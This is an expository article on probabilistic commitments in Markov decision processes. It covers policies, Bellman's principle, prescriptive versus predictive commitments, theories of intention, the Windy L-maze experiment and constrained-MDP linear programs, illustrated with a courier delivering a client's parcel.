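# Commitments as constraints on an agent's future policies

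## Sequential decisions and policies

In decision theory and research on multi-agent systems, a commitment is a restriction that an agent places on its own future conduct. The agent rules out some courses of action and does the best it can with the rest. People make commitments when they sign contracts or promise to meet deadlines. Software agents and robots that share a task can make them too, so that one agent can plan its own work without tracking everything another does. In *Minimizing Maximum Regret in Commitment Constrained Sequential Decision Making*, Zhang, Singh and Durfee (2017) give the example of an agent that commits to free up a tool by a certain time. If the two agents share only the tool, the second can plan around that commitment and ignore everything else the first one does.

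Researchers in artificial intelligence study how an agent should plan after making a commitment, when actions may fail and circumstances may change. Game theorists ask when a player gains by giving up options, and whether the other players should believe that it has given them up. Economists and philosophers study people who try to restrict their own later choices. All of these researchers need to specify what the agent was choosing among before it committed. When an agent makes a series of decisions with chance events between them, it chooses among policies. A policy is a rule that specifies the action to take, or the probability of each action, in every situation the agent may reach.

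### The decision process

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Puterman and Chan (2022), in *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes*, describe it as a repeated cycle. The agent observes the state of the system and chooses an action. It receives a reward, and the system moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the action. Then the agent chooses again. In a finite-horizon process the cycle stops after a fixed number of rounds. To specify one, a modeller has to supply:

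- a set of states S;
- for each state s, a set of available actions A(s);
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- rewards R(s, a), a number for each action in each state, with costs entered as negative rewards;
- a start state s₀;
- a horizon H, the number of decisions, which the agent takes at times 0, 1, …, H − 1.

The state must contain everything that affects what happens next, so that, given the state and the action, the rewards and transition probabilities do not depend on anything earlier. This is called the Markov property. If something earlier does matter, such as whether a driver filled the tank yesterday, the modeller must include it in the state, in this case as the amount of fuel left. Zhang and colleagues note that a finite horizon also makes time part of the state, since an agent with one decision left is in a different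 position from an agent in the same place with five left.

In this example, a courier carries a client's parcel and also has work of its own. At time 0 its only option is to set out. The trip leads to place B with probability 0.9 and to place C with probability 0.1. At B, the courier can either deliver the parcel at time 1, which earns it 0, or do its own work, which earns it 9. At C it cannot deliver the parcel, and its own work again earns 9. The process ends at time 2, so the horizon is H = 2.

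| Time | State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | Set out | 0 | B with probability 0.9, C with probability 0.1 |
| 1 | B | Deliver | 0 | Parcel with the client |
| 1 | B | Own work | 9 | Parcel still with the courier |
| 1 | C | Own work | 9 | Parcel still with the courier |

Zhang and colleagues use a similar two-step problem, in which an unlucky first step leaves the agent in a state where no plan is likely enough to reach the goal.

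### Kinds of policy

Policies differ in the information they use and in how they select an action. A Markovian policy depends only on the current state, while a history-dependent policy may also depend on earlier states and actions. A deterministic policy specifies one action for each situation, while a randomized policy gives a probability for each available action, and the agent chooses at random according to those probabilities. Puterman and Chan combine the two distinctions into four classes. The widest class, the history-dependent randomized policies, includes the other three, because a Markovian policy is a history-dependent policy that doesn't use the past, and a deterministic policy is a randomized policy that puts probability 1 on a single action.

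The courier has a real choice only at B, so its policy is specified by one number q, the probability that it delivers when at B. The two deterministic policies are q = 0 (always do its own work) and q = 1 (always deliver), and the values in between are randomized policies. Remembering the past would not give the courier any more policies, because only one history leads to each place. If two roads led to B, a history-dependent courier could deliver after taking the northern road and do its own work after taking the southern one. A Markovian courier would have to use the same q after either road, unless the modeller included the road in the state.

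History-dependent policies require a lot of memory. A process with ten states and two actions in each can have up to 20⁵, or 3.2 million, histories five steps after a known start. A history-dependent policy needs an entry for each of these, while a Markovian policy needs only ten entries for that step. Puterman and Chan conclude that agents generally cannot implement policies of the widest class over long horizons, although "best" cannot be defined in the theory without that class.

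Once the agent has settled on a policy, the probability of any course of events is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the transition probabilities along the way. For the courier, the sequence in which it sets out, reaches B and delivers has probability 0.9 × q. The courier controls q but not whether the trip ends at B or at C, so even if it always delivers when it can (q = 1), the parcel reaches the client only nine times in ten.

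### Value

To compare policies the agent needs a measure of how good each one is. The usual measure is value: the expected total reward from a given state to the end of the process. For a policy π and a state s that the agent occupies at time t,

V^π(s) = E[ Σ R(s_k, a_k) | s_t = s, π ],

where the sum runs over the remaining decision times k = t, …, H − 1, and the expectation E weights every possible course of events by its probability under π. An optimal policy is one whose value no other policy exceeds, from any state.

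An agent that ranks policies by expected reward is neutral towards risk. In an example from Puterman and Chan, such an agent is indifferent between a guaranteed $100 and an even chance of $200 or nothing. A modeller who wants a cautious agent can replace the rewards with a utility function that gives less weight to large gains, which may change the optimal policy. Most of the MDP literature keeps to the risk-neutral case.

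For the courier the calculation is short. At C it earns 9. At B it earns 9 with probability 1 − q and 0 otherwise, so the value there is 9(1 − q). From the start the value is

0.9 × 9(1 − q) + 0.1 × 9 = 9 − 8.1q.

A courier that never delivers earns 9, while one that always delivers at B earns 0.9 on average, all of it from the one trip in ten that goes to C. Each increase in the courier's chance of delivering lowers its expected reward, and its rewards don't reflect the parcel's value to the client.

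### Bellman's principle of optimality

When there is only one number to choose, the best policy is easy to find by inspection, but larger problems do not allow this. Computing the return of every policy and keeping the best is also impractical when the horizon is long. *MDP Basics and Planning* (Zhang, 2025) points out that evaluating even one policy by listing everything that could happen under it takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the horizon.

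The mathematician Richard Bellman found the way round this in the early 1950s. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, argued that the method of listing everything demands too much information. An agent does not need the complete sequence of its future decisions. It needs a prescription that picks out a decision from the current state, whatever that state turns out to be. One of his examples has two gold mines and a single digging machine, which may break beyond repair each time the owner uses it. The best rule for the owner compares the two mines by the gold left in each and the risk of losing the machine there. How the gold came to be at its present level is irrelevant. (Bellman warned that the particular comparison that works for the mines, immediate expected gain against immediate expected loss, fails in more complicated problems. The reliance on the current state does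 not fail.)

Underneath this lies what Bellman called the principle of optimality. Whatever the first state and the first decision, the remaining decisions of an optimal policy must themselves form an optimal policy from the state that results. As an equation, with V*(s) for the highest value that any policy achieves from s,

V*(s) = max_a [ R(s, a) + Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) ],

where V* is 0 for every state at the horizon, since no decisions remain there. The best the agent can do from s is to take the action with the largest sum of immediate reward and expected best value of the next state.

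The agent can solve the equation backward, starting with the last decision and finding the best action for each state it might then be in. The values of those actions become the future values in the next-to-last decision, and so on back to the start. The work grows only in proportion to the horizon. Zhang proves by induction that the result is optimal. If the values for time t + 1 are correct, the most the agent can get from any state it reaches next is V*, so the bracket in the equation is the most that an action at time t can be worth. Randomizing at time t gives a weighted average of the brackets for different actions, which cannot exceed the largest of them, so the agent loses nothing by taking the best action. The lecture notes *Markovian Policy* use a similar induction to show that the best achievable value depends on the history only through the current state.

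An agent that is free to choose any policy needs neither memory nor randomization, because some deterministic Markovian policy is always among the best. This may not hold once a commitment constrains the agent. Zhang, Durfee and colleagues (2016), in *Commitment Semantics for Sequential Decision Making under Reward Uncertainty*, point out that such an agent may do best by randomizing to balance reward against the demands of the commitment.

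If the agent judges a policy only by its value from the start, the principle must be limited to states that the policy reaches with positive probability. *Overview of MDP Models* states it in this form, requiring the rest of an optimal policy to be optimal from every such state. Otherwise, the agent could substitute a better continuation at that state and raise the value of the whole policy. This argument does not apply to states that the policy never reaches, because a poor choice there does not lower the policy's value from the start.

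Worked backwards, the courier's problem takes three lines:

- At B, V* is the larger of 0 (deliver) and 9 (own work), which is 9.
- At C, V* is 9, since there is only one action.
- At the start, V* is 0 + 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 9 = 9.

The optimal policy is q = 0. The uncommitted courier earns 9 wherever it ends up, and it never delivers. This would be true even if its own work earned only a hundredth of a unit, because delivery earns it nothing and under the principle it takes the better action at B, regardless of anything it may have said at the start.

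### The client

The client is a second agent with its own rewards, and its plans may depend on whether the parcel comes. Game theorists describe such situations using the Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can get a higher expected payoff by changing only its own strategy. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and finitely many pure (non-random) strategies has at least one such equilibrium, provided that the players may randomize.

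As long as the courier's rewards stay the same, its own work at B gives it a higher reward than delivery whatever the client does, so the courier does its own work instead of delivering for the client in every equilibrium. Nash's *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951) assumes that each participant acts independently, without collaboration or communication, so a promise has no effect unless the modeller builds it into the game.

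The client still wants the parcel, and the courier may be willing to make a commitment. But it cannot sensibly promise that the parcel will arrive, since one trip in ten goes to C. What would it mean, then, for the courier to commit to the delivery, and how would it act once it had?

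## What it means to commit to a set of policies

The courier can commit itself by ruling out some values of q, its probability of delivering when it is at B, while staying free to choose among the rest. Such a commitment divides an agent's policies into those it may follow and those it may not. If Π is the class of policies open to the agent and c is the commitment, the committed set Π_c contains every policy in Π that satisfies c. The agent keeps its commitment by following any policy in Π_c.

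If the committed set Π_c is the whole of Π, the agent has committed to nothing. If it contains a single policy, the agent has settled all its future conduct. Most commitments lie in between. An agent with two commitments must follow a policy that belongs to both committed sets, so a further commitment can narrow its choice but never widen it.

### The probabilistic commitment

The courier could tell the client exactly which values of q it has ruled out, but the client cares about the parcel and not about q. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Semantics and algorithms for trustworthy commitment achievement under model uncertainty*, therefore describe a committed set by what its policies are likely to achieve. Their probabilistic commitment is a triple c = (Φ, T, ρ), where

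- Φ is a set of states, which the other agent would like to see come about;
- T is the time at which the process should be in one of those states, and is no later than the horizon H;
- ρ is the lowest acceptable probability of this happening.

The agent that makes the commitment is the provider, and the agent that relies on it is the recipient. The provider must follow a policy π for which

Pr(S_T ∈ Φ | S_0 = s₀; π) ≥ ρ,

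where S_T is the state at time T. The provider works out this probability from the start state, before anything has happened. It may exceed ρ but not fall short of it. The inequality concerns the state at time T itself, so a provider that wants to promise delivery by T needs a state that records whether it has already delivered.

Zhang and colleagues state the inequality for a provider that may be unsure which decision process it faces. The K candidate processes share the same states and actions but may differ in rewards and transition probabilities, and the provider knows the initial probability of each. The left-hand side is then an average over the candidates. The policy may depend on the history, since past rewards and transitions are evidence about which candidate is true. With a single candidate, the condition reduces to the inequality above.

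For the courier, let Φ contain the one state "parcel with the client", and let T = 2 and ρ = 0.8. The parcel arrives with probability 0.9q, so the courier needs 0.9q ≥ 0.8, or q ≥ 8/9. Its committed set contains the policies with q between 8/9 and 1. Its expected reward, 9 − 8.1q, falls as q rises, so it does best at q = 8/9, where it expects 1.8. Other values of ρ give other sets:

| ρ | Committed set | Best expected reward in the set |
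|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every q from 0 to 1 | 9 |
| 0.5 | q from 5/9 to 1 | 4.5 |
| 0.8 | q from 8/9 to 1 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | q = 1 only | 0.9 |
| Above 0.9 | Empty | None |

Each set in the table contains the ones below it, because raising ρ can only remove policies. Above 0.9, no policy satisfies the commitment, so it is infeasible. An earlier deadline has a similar effect on a commitment to reach a state by a given time. Durfee and Singh (2015), in *Commitment Semantics for Sequential Decision Making Under Reward Uncertainty* (a symposium paper with the same title as the 2016 conference paper by Zhang, Durfee and colleagues), give an example in which a provider can trade a higher probability for an earlier deadline. A software agent can promise an analysis within two minutes with probability at least 0.95, or within one minute with probability only 0.5. A human operator gets ready to use the analysis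 if she receives the slower promise, but starts on the analysis herself if she receives the faster one, in case the agent fails.

### Prescriptive and predictive commitments

The same triple could serve as a forecast. A provider would choose whatever policy suited it, calculate the probability that the policy would reach Φ by T, and announce that probability as ρ. Zhang and colleagues call this a predictive semantics. Their own semantics is prescriptive, which means the provider's choice of policy depends on the ρ it has committed to.

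A courier that only forecasts would choose q = 0 and announce that the parcel will arrive with probability 0. The forecast would be accurate but would not help the client. If the courier had its own reason to choose q = 8/9, it could announce 0.8, and the client might plan around that number. But the courier could drop to q = 0 as soon as its own work became more attractive, and it would owe the client at most a revised forecast. If the courier instead makes a prescriptive commitment to a probability of at least 0.8, the client can still plan around that number, and the courier may not switch to a policy that would bring the probability below it.

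### Why the provider commits to actions

Durfee and Singh argue that earlier researchers were wrong to treat commitments as promises about states of the world. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The provider's actions have uncertain outcomes.
2. The provider controls which actions it takes, but not what they lead to.
3. An agent can commit only to what it controls.
4. Therefore the provider can commit only to how it acts.

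Zhang and colleagues' 2016 paper lists three reasons why a commitment might go unfulfilled, taken from earlier work by Xuan and Lesser. The provider's actions may not have the intended effect. Its wishes may change, so that it would rather do something else. Or its beliefs about the situation may change, including its belief that the recipient still needs the result. Only the first reason matters for this argument. If every action had a certain outcome, a courier that committed to the right actions would also be committing to the delivery.

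The claim about control is part of the Markov decision process and also appears in older theories of intention. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) presents a logic of beliefs, desires and intentions in which an agent that intends a basic action must attempt it, but the environment determines whether the attempt succeeds.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that an agent can commit only to what it controls. The mathematics of decision processes does not establish this claim, and ordinary speech seems to contradict it, since shops guarantee delivery dates although they do not control the traffic. The claim is plausible if a commitment is a requirement that the agent can be sure of meeting, but much less plausible if committing to an outcome means accepting the blame or paying when it does not occur. The argument therefore works best for commitments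 meant to guide the provider's conduct, and less well for those meant to settle who bears a loss.

Zhang and colleagues let the provider choose any policy from the set of those likely enough to succeed, because they want it to have as much freedom to pursue its own aims as the recipient's needs allow. Committing to a single policy would cover every situation but remove that freedom. Committing to a single action would be too crude, because the right action depends on the agent's situation, and at C the courier cannot deliver at all.

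Whether the provider has kept its commitment then depends on its policy, not on where the parcel ends up. Durfee and Singh (2016), in *On the Trustworthy Fulfillment of Commitments*, use this test to decide whether an agent deserves trust. A courier that follows q = 1 and reaches C has kept its commitment, even though the client receives nothing. A courier that follows q = 0.5 has broken its commitment even if it reaches B and delivers the parcel, because its policy gave the client only a 0.45 chance of delivery from the start.

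A courier that follows q = 8/9 also keeps its commitment under the definition, though this is harder to accept. It may reach B, where it could deliver, and do its own work instead because of a random draw. It expects two failures in every ten trips, one caused by the road and the other by its own policy. Durfee and Singh accept cases like this. They describe a robot with a perfectly reliable switch that commits to opening a gate with probability only 0.5, because it expects that the job won't be worth doing half the time. The courier promised the client a 0.8 probability of delivery and provides it, whatever causes the failures. A client that wants delivery whenever it is possible should ask for 0.9, which only q = 1 satisfies.

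### The surgeon

Zhang and colleagues support their view with the example of a surgeon who agrees to operate on a patient. The two want the same thing, but the planned procedure may not work, or the surgeon may find a more urgent problem during the operation. The patient relies on the surgeon to respond to whatever turns up, within the standards of good practice. If the surgeon does so and the operation ends badly, the patient may still have been right to trust the surgeon.

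The example supports the idea that a commitment restricts how an agent may act. We wouldn't say that a competent surgeon broke a promise whenever a patient failed to recover, and we would want the surgeon to adapt to what the first incision showed. Standards of practice work much like a committed set of policies, since they exclude some ways of operating and let the surgeon choose among the others.

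A surgeon's commitment to standards of practice fits the triple (Φ, T, ρ) less well. A surgeon who stops the planned repair to deal with a burst artery does so for the patient's sake. If Φ contains only the states in which the repair is complete, stopping counts towards the permitted failures just as leaving for lunch would. The provider could allow for emergencies by lowering ρ, or could include in Φ the states in which the patient survives with the repair undone. Both require someone to foresee the emergency when the commitment is made. Standards of practice also cover conduct in situations that no one listed beforehand, and there is no obvious way to express that with a single probability.

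### The recipient wanted the outcome

The client may object that it wanted its parcel delivered, whatever the courier's policy. An established line of research on software agents also judges commitments by their outcomes. In *PROMOCA*, a language for modelling agents and checking whether they fulfil their commitments (Günay, Liu and Zhang, 2016), a debtor commits to a creditor to bring about some condition, often in return for something else. For example, a merchant's commitment to deliver goods becomes active when the customer pays. It is fulfilled when the goods arrive, even if somebody else brings them, and violated if they do not.

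The two accounts differ on whether a late delivery violates a commitment. Günay and colleagues imagine a merchant who always sets out to deliver but who, in bad weather, arrives on time with probability 0.9. They count a late delivery as an unintentional violation, which the merchant can make up for with a refund. A merchant who always sets out never violates a probabilistic commitment with ρ at or below 0.9, even when a delivery is late.

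Judging by outcomes has an advantage because the client can see whether the goods have arrived but cannot see q. After one missing parcel, the client may be unable to tell an unlucky courier with q = 1 from a selfish one with q = 0. However, a rule about outcomes gives the courier little guidance beforehand on how much of its own work to sacrifice for a slightly better chance of delivery, whereas the inequality specifies the amount exactly.

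The objection is also slightly wrong to contrast outcomes with effort. A courier that follows a policy with a 0.7 chance of delivery has broken a commitment with ρ = 0.8, however hard it works. The commitment gives the recipient a minimum probability of delivery. The recipient can ask for a higher minimum, up to 0.9, which is the most this courier can offer however the commitment is worded.

The client might still want something in return if the parcel doesn't come, and a committed set can provide for that. As Durfee and Singh note, a policy, unlike a plan, also covers the states the agent reaches after things go wrong. If the courier could pay refunds, the client could ask for a commitment that excludes every policy without a refund at C. This would give the client most of what the merchant's customer has. The client still couldn't check the courier's policy.

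Part of the disagreement arises because the two groups study different settings. Merchants and customers have different interests, and a rule that holds the merchant liable for the weather gives it a reason to check the forecast. Zhang and colleagues assume that agents already want to cooperate, and ask what an honest provider should do when it cannot be certain of success.

### When a better offer turns up

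Rival accounts of commitment differ most clearly in what they allow when the agent finds something better to do. Suppose that on one in nine visits to B, the courier finds that its own work pays 20 instead of 9, while at C it always pays 9. The courier knows about these offers in advance but cannot predict when one will come.

With ρ = 0.8, the courier may take every such offer if it delivers on all its other visits to B. The parcel then arrives with probability 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8, which exactly meets the commitment. The courier's expected reward is 0.9 × 1/9 × 20 + 0.1 × 9, or 2.9. If the good offers came on one visit in three, the courier could accept only a third of them. The commitment limits how often the courier may put itself first, but the courier chooses when to do so. Zhang and colleagues (2016) mention a seller who suspects that more lucrative orders will arrive later. Such a seller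 can start with a less demanding commitment, which leaves it freer to accept those orders.

A provider that has only made a forecast can still take any offer, good or poor. In Coordinators, a project funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, providers sent new probabilities when their plans changed, and recipients adjusted. The updates kept everyone informed but did not limit what a provider could do.

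At the other extreme, an agent can commit to one fixed policy. Some methods for planning in teams compute a joint solution and assign each agent a single policy, which it must follow exactly because the others' policies were chosen on the assumption that it will. A courier that has fixed q = 8/9 regardless of pay must ignore the offer and go by its random number. The client's chance of a parcel is still 0.8, but the courier's expected reward is only about 1.9, which is 1.0 less than when it can choose freely within the committed set.

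A courier that pursues delivery single-mindedly puts everything else aside until it has done all it can. It follows q = 1, turns down every offer, and earns 0.9. Researchers who build software to detect abandoned commitments have assumed that providers behave this way, because an observer can then conclude that an agent has given up as soon as its actions fit no plan for reaching the goal. Zhang and colleagues object that the requirement is too strict for an agent that has several commitments to keep and its own work to do.

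The courier might instead promise to deliver only under certain conditions. A condition such as "if you pay first" is harmless, but "I will deliver unless something better comes up" makes the promise meaningless, because it lets the courier take any offer they prefer. Durfee and Singh give nearly the same example. Even when the conditions are honest, the provider may be unable to list them all. A factory can deliver on time only if its suppliers meet their deadlines, its workers don't strike and its shippers turn up. The provider could instead attach a penalty for withdrawing, but the recipient still would not know how likely the provider is to withdraw and pay it.

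A probabilistic commitment replaces the list of conditions with a single number, ρ. Zhang and colleagues explain that a conditional commitment guarantees the result in exactly the cases where its conditions hold, whereas a probabilistic commitment guarantees it in some set of possible histories whose total probability is at least ρ, without specifying which ones. The recipient therefore loses information, since a client told "with probability 0.8" instead of "unless it snows" no longer knows to check the weather.

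### Commitment as intention

Alonso (2024) observes in *A Hybrid View of Commitment* that philosophers of action usually connect commitment with intention, while writers on ethics connect it mainly with the endorsement of a norm. The work on intention has had more influence on artificial intelligence, largely through the philosopher Michael Bratman. *Commitments and conventions* (Jennings, 1993), a survey of how software agents coordinate, summarizes the roles that Bratman gives to commitment. An agent with limited time cannot weigh its options forever, so it must eventually settle on one. It can then plan its other activities on the assumption that it will do what it intends. It must also work out how to carry out its intention.

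Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, turned these ideas into a formal theory by specifying when an agent may drop a goal. Their central notion, as Jennings restates it, is the persistent goal. An agent has a persistent goal to achieve G, relative to a motivation M, if it believes that G is currently false and wants it to become true, and if it will go on wanting this until it comes to believe one of the following:

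- G is now true;
- G will never be true;
- the motivation M no longer holds.

Whether the courier may take the better offer depends on why it wants to deliver the parcel. If it wants to deliver because the client needs the parcel, the offer makes no difference and the courier must still deliver. If it wants to deliver because it has nothing better to do, the offer removes that motivation and the courier may stop.

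Other researchers chose different rules for dropping goals. Rao and Georgeff define a blindly committed agent, which keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded, and a single-minded one, which also drops the intention if it stops believing success is possible. Both would refuse the offer at B. Their open-minded agent keeps an intention only while the intended result is still one of its goals, so it may take the offer if the offer changes its goals. Jennings mentions a proposal by Galliers that lets an agent drop a commitment whenever a conflicting alternative ranks higher, so the courier could take any offer it preferred.

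Jennings thought that these theories failed to separate commitments from conventions, and that designers should. In Jennings's terms, a commitment is a pledge to follow a course of action, and a convention is a rule about when to reconsider the pledge and what to do then. A designer can then combine the same commitment with a strict convention in one system and a lenient one in another. A convention can also require an agent that gives up to tell the others. The triple (Φ, T, ρ) contains no such requirement, so a courier stuck at C may leave the client waiting until time 2, unless the client has obtained a further commitment that excludes policies in which the courier gives no warning.

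Durfee and Singh's more serious objection to rules for dropping goals is that they don't guide an agent's choices while it still has the goal. Suppose the courier can take a shortcut that saves some fuel but leads to B only seven times in ten. It takes the shortcut, ends up at C, correctly concludes that delivery has become impossible, and drops the goal. A rule that lets it drop impossible goals permits all of this. A rule against all risk would be no better, because every route carries some. Under the inequality, no policy that always takes the shortcut belongs to the committed set for ρ = 0.8, because such a policy delivers with probability at most 0.7.

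Unlike the triple, the theories of intention explain how an agent comes to have a purpose, how it stops deliberating, and why it looks for ways to carry out what it has decided. Zhang and colleagues deal with a narrower problem, in which the commitment is given and the agent has a complete model of the possibilities.

### Strategies that remove the alternatives

Logicians have studied commitments that remove an agent's other options. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) is a formal language for claims such as "this agent can make sure that the system never crashes, whatever the other agents do". Such a claim is true if the agent has a strategy that guarantees the result. A strategy in ATL corresponds to a deterministic policy.

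In *Alternating-time Temporal Logics with Irrevocable Strategies*, Ågotnes, Goranko and Jamroga (2007) found that agents in standard ATL are not bound by their strategies. Their example is an agent that can either wait or take control of a shared resource. If it takes control, it has the resource for one step and can never get it again. In standard ATL, the agent can keep the resource available forever by always waiting, since at every moment it could take control at the next step. But an agent that follows this strategy will never take control, so it is odd to say that the resource is available to it.

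Their remedy is to change the model when the agent adopts a strategy. In every state, they delete all the agent's actions except the one the strategy selects, and they evaluate any further claims in the reduced model. There the waiting agent can only wait, so the claim that it could take the resource is false. In terms of policies, the committed set has one member, and the commitment is irrevocable. A courier bound in this way to deliver at B has no decision to make when the better offer comes, because its own work is no longer among its actions.

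This treatment suits some systems well. In a follow-up paper, *Strategic Commitment and Release in Logics for Multi-Agent Systems*, Ågotnes, Goranko and Jamroga describe a designer who wants an operating system that no group of programs can crash. If the operating system could replace its own algorithm while running, the designer's proof would guarantee nothing. Ågotnes et al. concede that the rule is too rigid for people, and give the example of two researchers, Alex and Bob, who agree not to start any other paper until they have submitted their joint one. It would be absurd to hold them to this after submission, or to hold Bob to it if Alex has left research for good. The paper therefore considers commitments that end once the agents reach the goal or can no longer reach it. If a third researcher, Chris, proposes another paper before the joint one is finished, Bob has to decline for now,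 but he can promise to start it as soon as the first is done.

Zhang and colleagues use a similar but looser restriction. They remove whole policies rather than single actions, so the courier with ρ = 0.8 can still do its own work at B on some visits. In both cases the theorist does the removing. A real courier at B still has both options, and neither theory explains what would stop it from taking the wrong one.

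### The Windy L-maze

Zhang and colleagues tested their semantics against a forecast and against single-minded pursuit in the Windy L-maze, a small simulated world where two corridors meet at a corner. The provider starts four cells from the corner in one corridor, and the recipient starts three cells from it in the other. They have ten steps. The recipient earns 0.1 for each step it spends in its starting cell and 3 for each step in the corner. Wind from an open door in the corner makes the recipient's moves towards the corner succeed only one time in ten. If the provider enters the corner, the door closes for good and all the recipient's moves succeed. The provider's moves always succeed, so it can close the door at time 4 at the earliest.

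The provider earns 0.1 for each step in its starting cell. It does not know at first what the rest of its corridor is worth. There are three possibilities, all equally likely:

- every other cell is worth nothing;
- every other cell carries a penalty, which rises from 1 beside the starting cell to 4 in the corner;
- every other cell carries a bonus of the same size as the penalty would be.

The provider finds out which of these holds when it collects its first reward in the corridor.

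In the predictive version, the provider follows the policy that is best for itself. It goes down the corridor to find out its rewards, continues to the corner if there is a bonus, and otherwise turns back, so it forecasts that the door will close with probability 1/3. In the single-minded version it heads for the corner regardless and closes the door with certainty. In the prescriptive version it commits to closing the door at time 4 with probability at least ρ, and follows the policy that is best for itself among those that satisfy the commitment. The recipient plans its own moves around the probability it receives in each case. These are the average total rewards that Zhang and colleagues report:

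| Type of commitment | Probability | Provider | Recipient | Joint reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 1/3 | 9.17 | 4.33 | 13.50 |
| Single-minded pursuit | 1.0 | 4.90 | 10.61 | 15.51 |
| Probabilistic commitment | 0.6 | 9.06 | 6.84 | 15.90 |
| Probabilistic commitment | 0.7 | 8.62 | 7.79 | 16.41 |
| Probabilistic commitment | 0.8 | 7.38 | 8.73 | 15.61 (as printed) |

The last total doesn't match its parts, since 7.38 and 8.73 add up to 16.11. The total is probably wrong, because both parts fall on a straight line with the figures for 0.7 and 1.0. A commitment with ρ = 0.7 gives the highest joint reward whichever figure is right. If the total is corrected to 16.11, 0.8 comes second and 0.6 third, the reverse of the printed order.

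A probability between the extremes does best because of the rewards in the maze. The provider is already partway down its corridor when it learns what the corridor is worth. If there is a bonus, it goes on to the corner for its own benefit. If the cells are worth nothing, going on to the corner and back reduces its reward by only 0.4 more than turning round would. If there is a penalty, the difference is 12.4. The figures in the table suggest that the recipient gains about 9.4 when the door closes. The two together therefore do best if the provider closes the door in the first two cases and turns back in the third, which means a probability of 2/3. Zhang and colleagues do not report a result for 2/3, but the same arithmetic gives a joint reward of about 16.5.

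The ranking depends on these numbers. If the provider had lost less than 9.4 to the penalty, the single-minded provider would have matched or beaten every other version. If the provider had lost more than 9.4 by going on even in the worthless corridor, the forecast would have come first. The experiment shows that an intermediate commitment can be best, though its designers built the maze to illustrate this. It also shows that the restriction on the provider matters in the worthless corridor, where a provider that has made no commitment turns round to avoid losing 0.4, and the recipient misses the 9.4 it would have gained from a closed door.

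## Finding the best policy inside the committed set

A provider that has made a commitment still has to choose among the policies that satisfy it. Suppose the provider knows its decision process exactly, including every reward and transition probability, so nothing it observes changes its model of it. It then has to find the policy in Π_c with the highest value from the start state.

The provider's best value under the commitment cannot exceed its best value without it, because every policy in Π_c is also in Π. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Efficient Querying for Cooperative Probabilistic Commitments*, use this argument to show that a provider's value never rises as ρ rises. If one of the provider's best policies already satisfies the commitment, the commitment does not lower its value. A commitment with ρ = 0.8 lowers the courier's expected reward by 7.2, from 9 to 1.8.

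The argument assumes that making the commitment doesn't change the rewards or transition probabilities. This is reasonable for a lone agent with stable preferences, but an agent can gain by giving up options if other agents respond to the commitment or if its own preferences would later change.

### Single states and the whole trip

Some commitments restrict the actions in each state separately. For example, the client might ask the courier never to do its own work at B. A modeller can enforce this by deleting "own work" from the actions available at B, which leaves an ordinary decision process with a shorter list of actions. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on results from Eitan Altman's 1999 book on constrained decision processes, includes such lists in its definition of an ordinary process. Bellman's equation still holds, with the maximum taken over the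 remaining actions. Working backward gives values of 0 at B, 9 at C and 0.9 at the start.

A required probability of delivery applies to the whole trip, so what the courier may do in one state depends on what it would have done in another, which it may never reach. With ρ = 0.8, the courier that finds work worth 20 on one in nine visits to B may accept it only if it delivers on all the others. Bellman's equation cannot take account of this dependence, because it compares the actions at B by their rewards from B onward. Since 9 and 20 both exceed 0, it selects the courier's own work every time. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, discuss an example by Haviv in which the best policy from the start is no longer the best solution of the same constrained problem from a state reached later.

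A process with a requirement of this sort is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). In the usual form, the agent maximizes the expected total of one reward while keeping the expected totals of one or more other rewards above fixed thresholds. A probabilistic commitment fits this form if the modeller adds a second reward, worth 1 when the process is in Φ at time T and 0 otherwise, because the expected total of that reward is the probability of being in Φ at T.

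### The linear program

The agent cannot solve the states one at a time, so the standard method is to solve them all together with a linear program. A linear program maximizes a weighted sum of variables, subject to equations and inequalities on weighted sums of the same variables.

The linear program's variables are the occupancy measures x(s, a), where x(s, a) is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s. Because time is part of the state in a finite-horizon process, the agent visits each state at most once, so x(s, a) is the probability that it will be in s and take a. Expected reward and the probability of delivery are both weighted sums of these variables. Using the policy's own probabilities as variables would introduce products, which a linear program does not allow. For example, to reach the client in two steps, the agent must choose the right action twice,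 and the chance of this is a product of two of the policy's probabilities.

The program is to maximize

Σ x(s, a) R(s, a), summed over all states and actions,

subject to

- **Non-negativity:** x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every s and a.
- **Flow:** Σ_a x(s′, a) = δ(s′, s₀) + Σ_{s,a} x(s, a) P(s′ | s, a) for every state s′ before the horizon.
- **Commitment:** Σ_{s,a} x(s, a) P(Φ_T | s, a) ≥ ρ.

The sum to maximize is the expected total reward, with each reward weighted by how often the agent collects it. The variables must be non-negative because they are probabilities.

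In the flow constraint, δ(s′, s₀) is 1 for the start state and 0 for every other state. The left side is the probability that the agent acts in s′, and the right side is the probability that it reaches s′. In *Finding Optimal Deterministic Policies for Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, Schmalz and Trevizan compare the program to a network of pipes. One unit of water enters at the start state and divides among the actions, and as much water leaves each later state as enters it.

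In the commitment constraint, P(Φ_T | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads directly to a state in Φ at time T. It is 0 unless s is a state at time T − 1. The constraint uses these probabilities to add up arrivals in Φ at time T, whereas Zhang and colleagues add up the occupancy of the states in Φ at that time. The two sums are equal, but counting arrivals also works when T is the horizon and the agent takes no further action. Without the commitment constraint, the program solves the uncommitted problem.

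For the courier with ρ = 0.8, the constraints are:

- x(Start, set out) = 1;
- x(B, deliver) + x(B, own work) = 0.9;
- x(C, own work) = 0.1;
- x(B, deliver) ≥ 0.8;
- no variable is negative.

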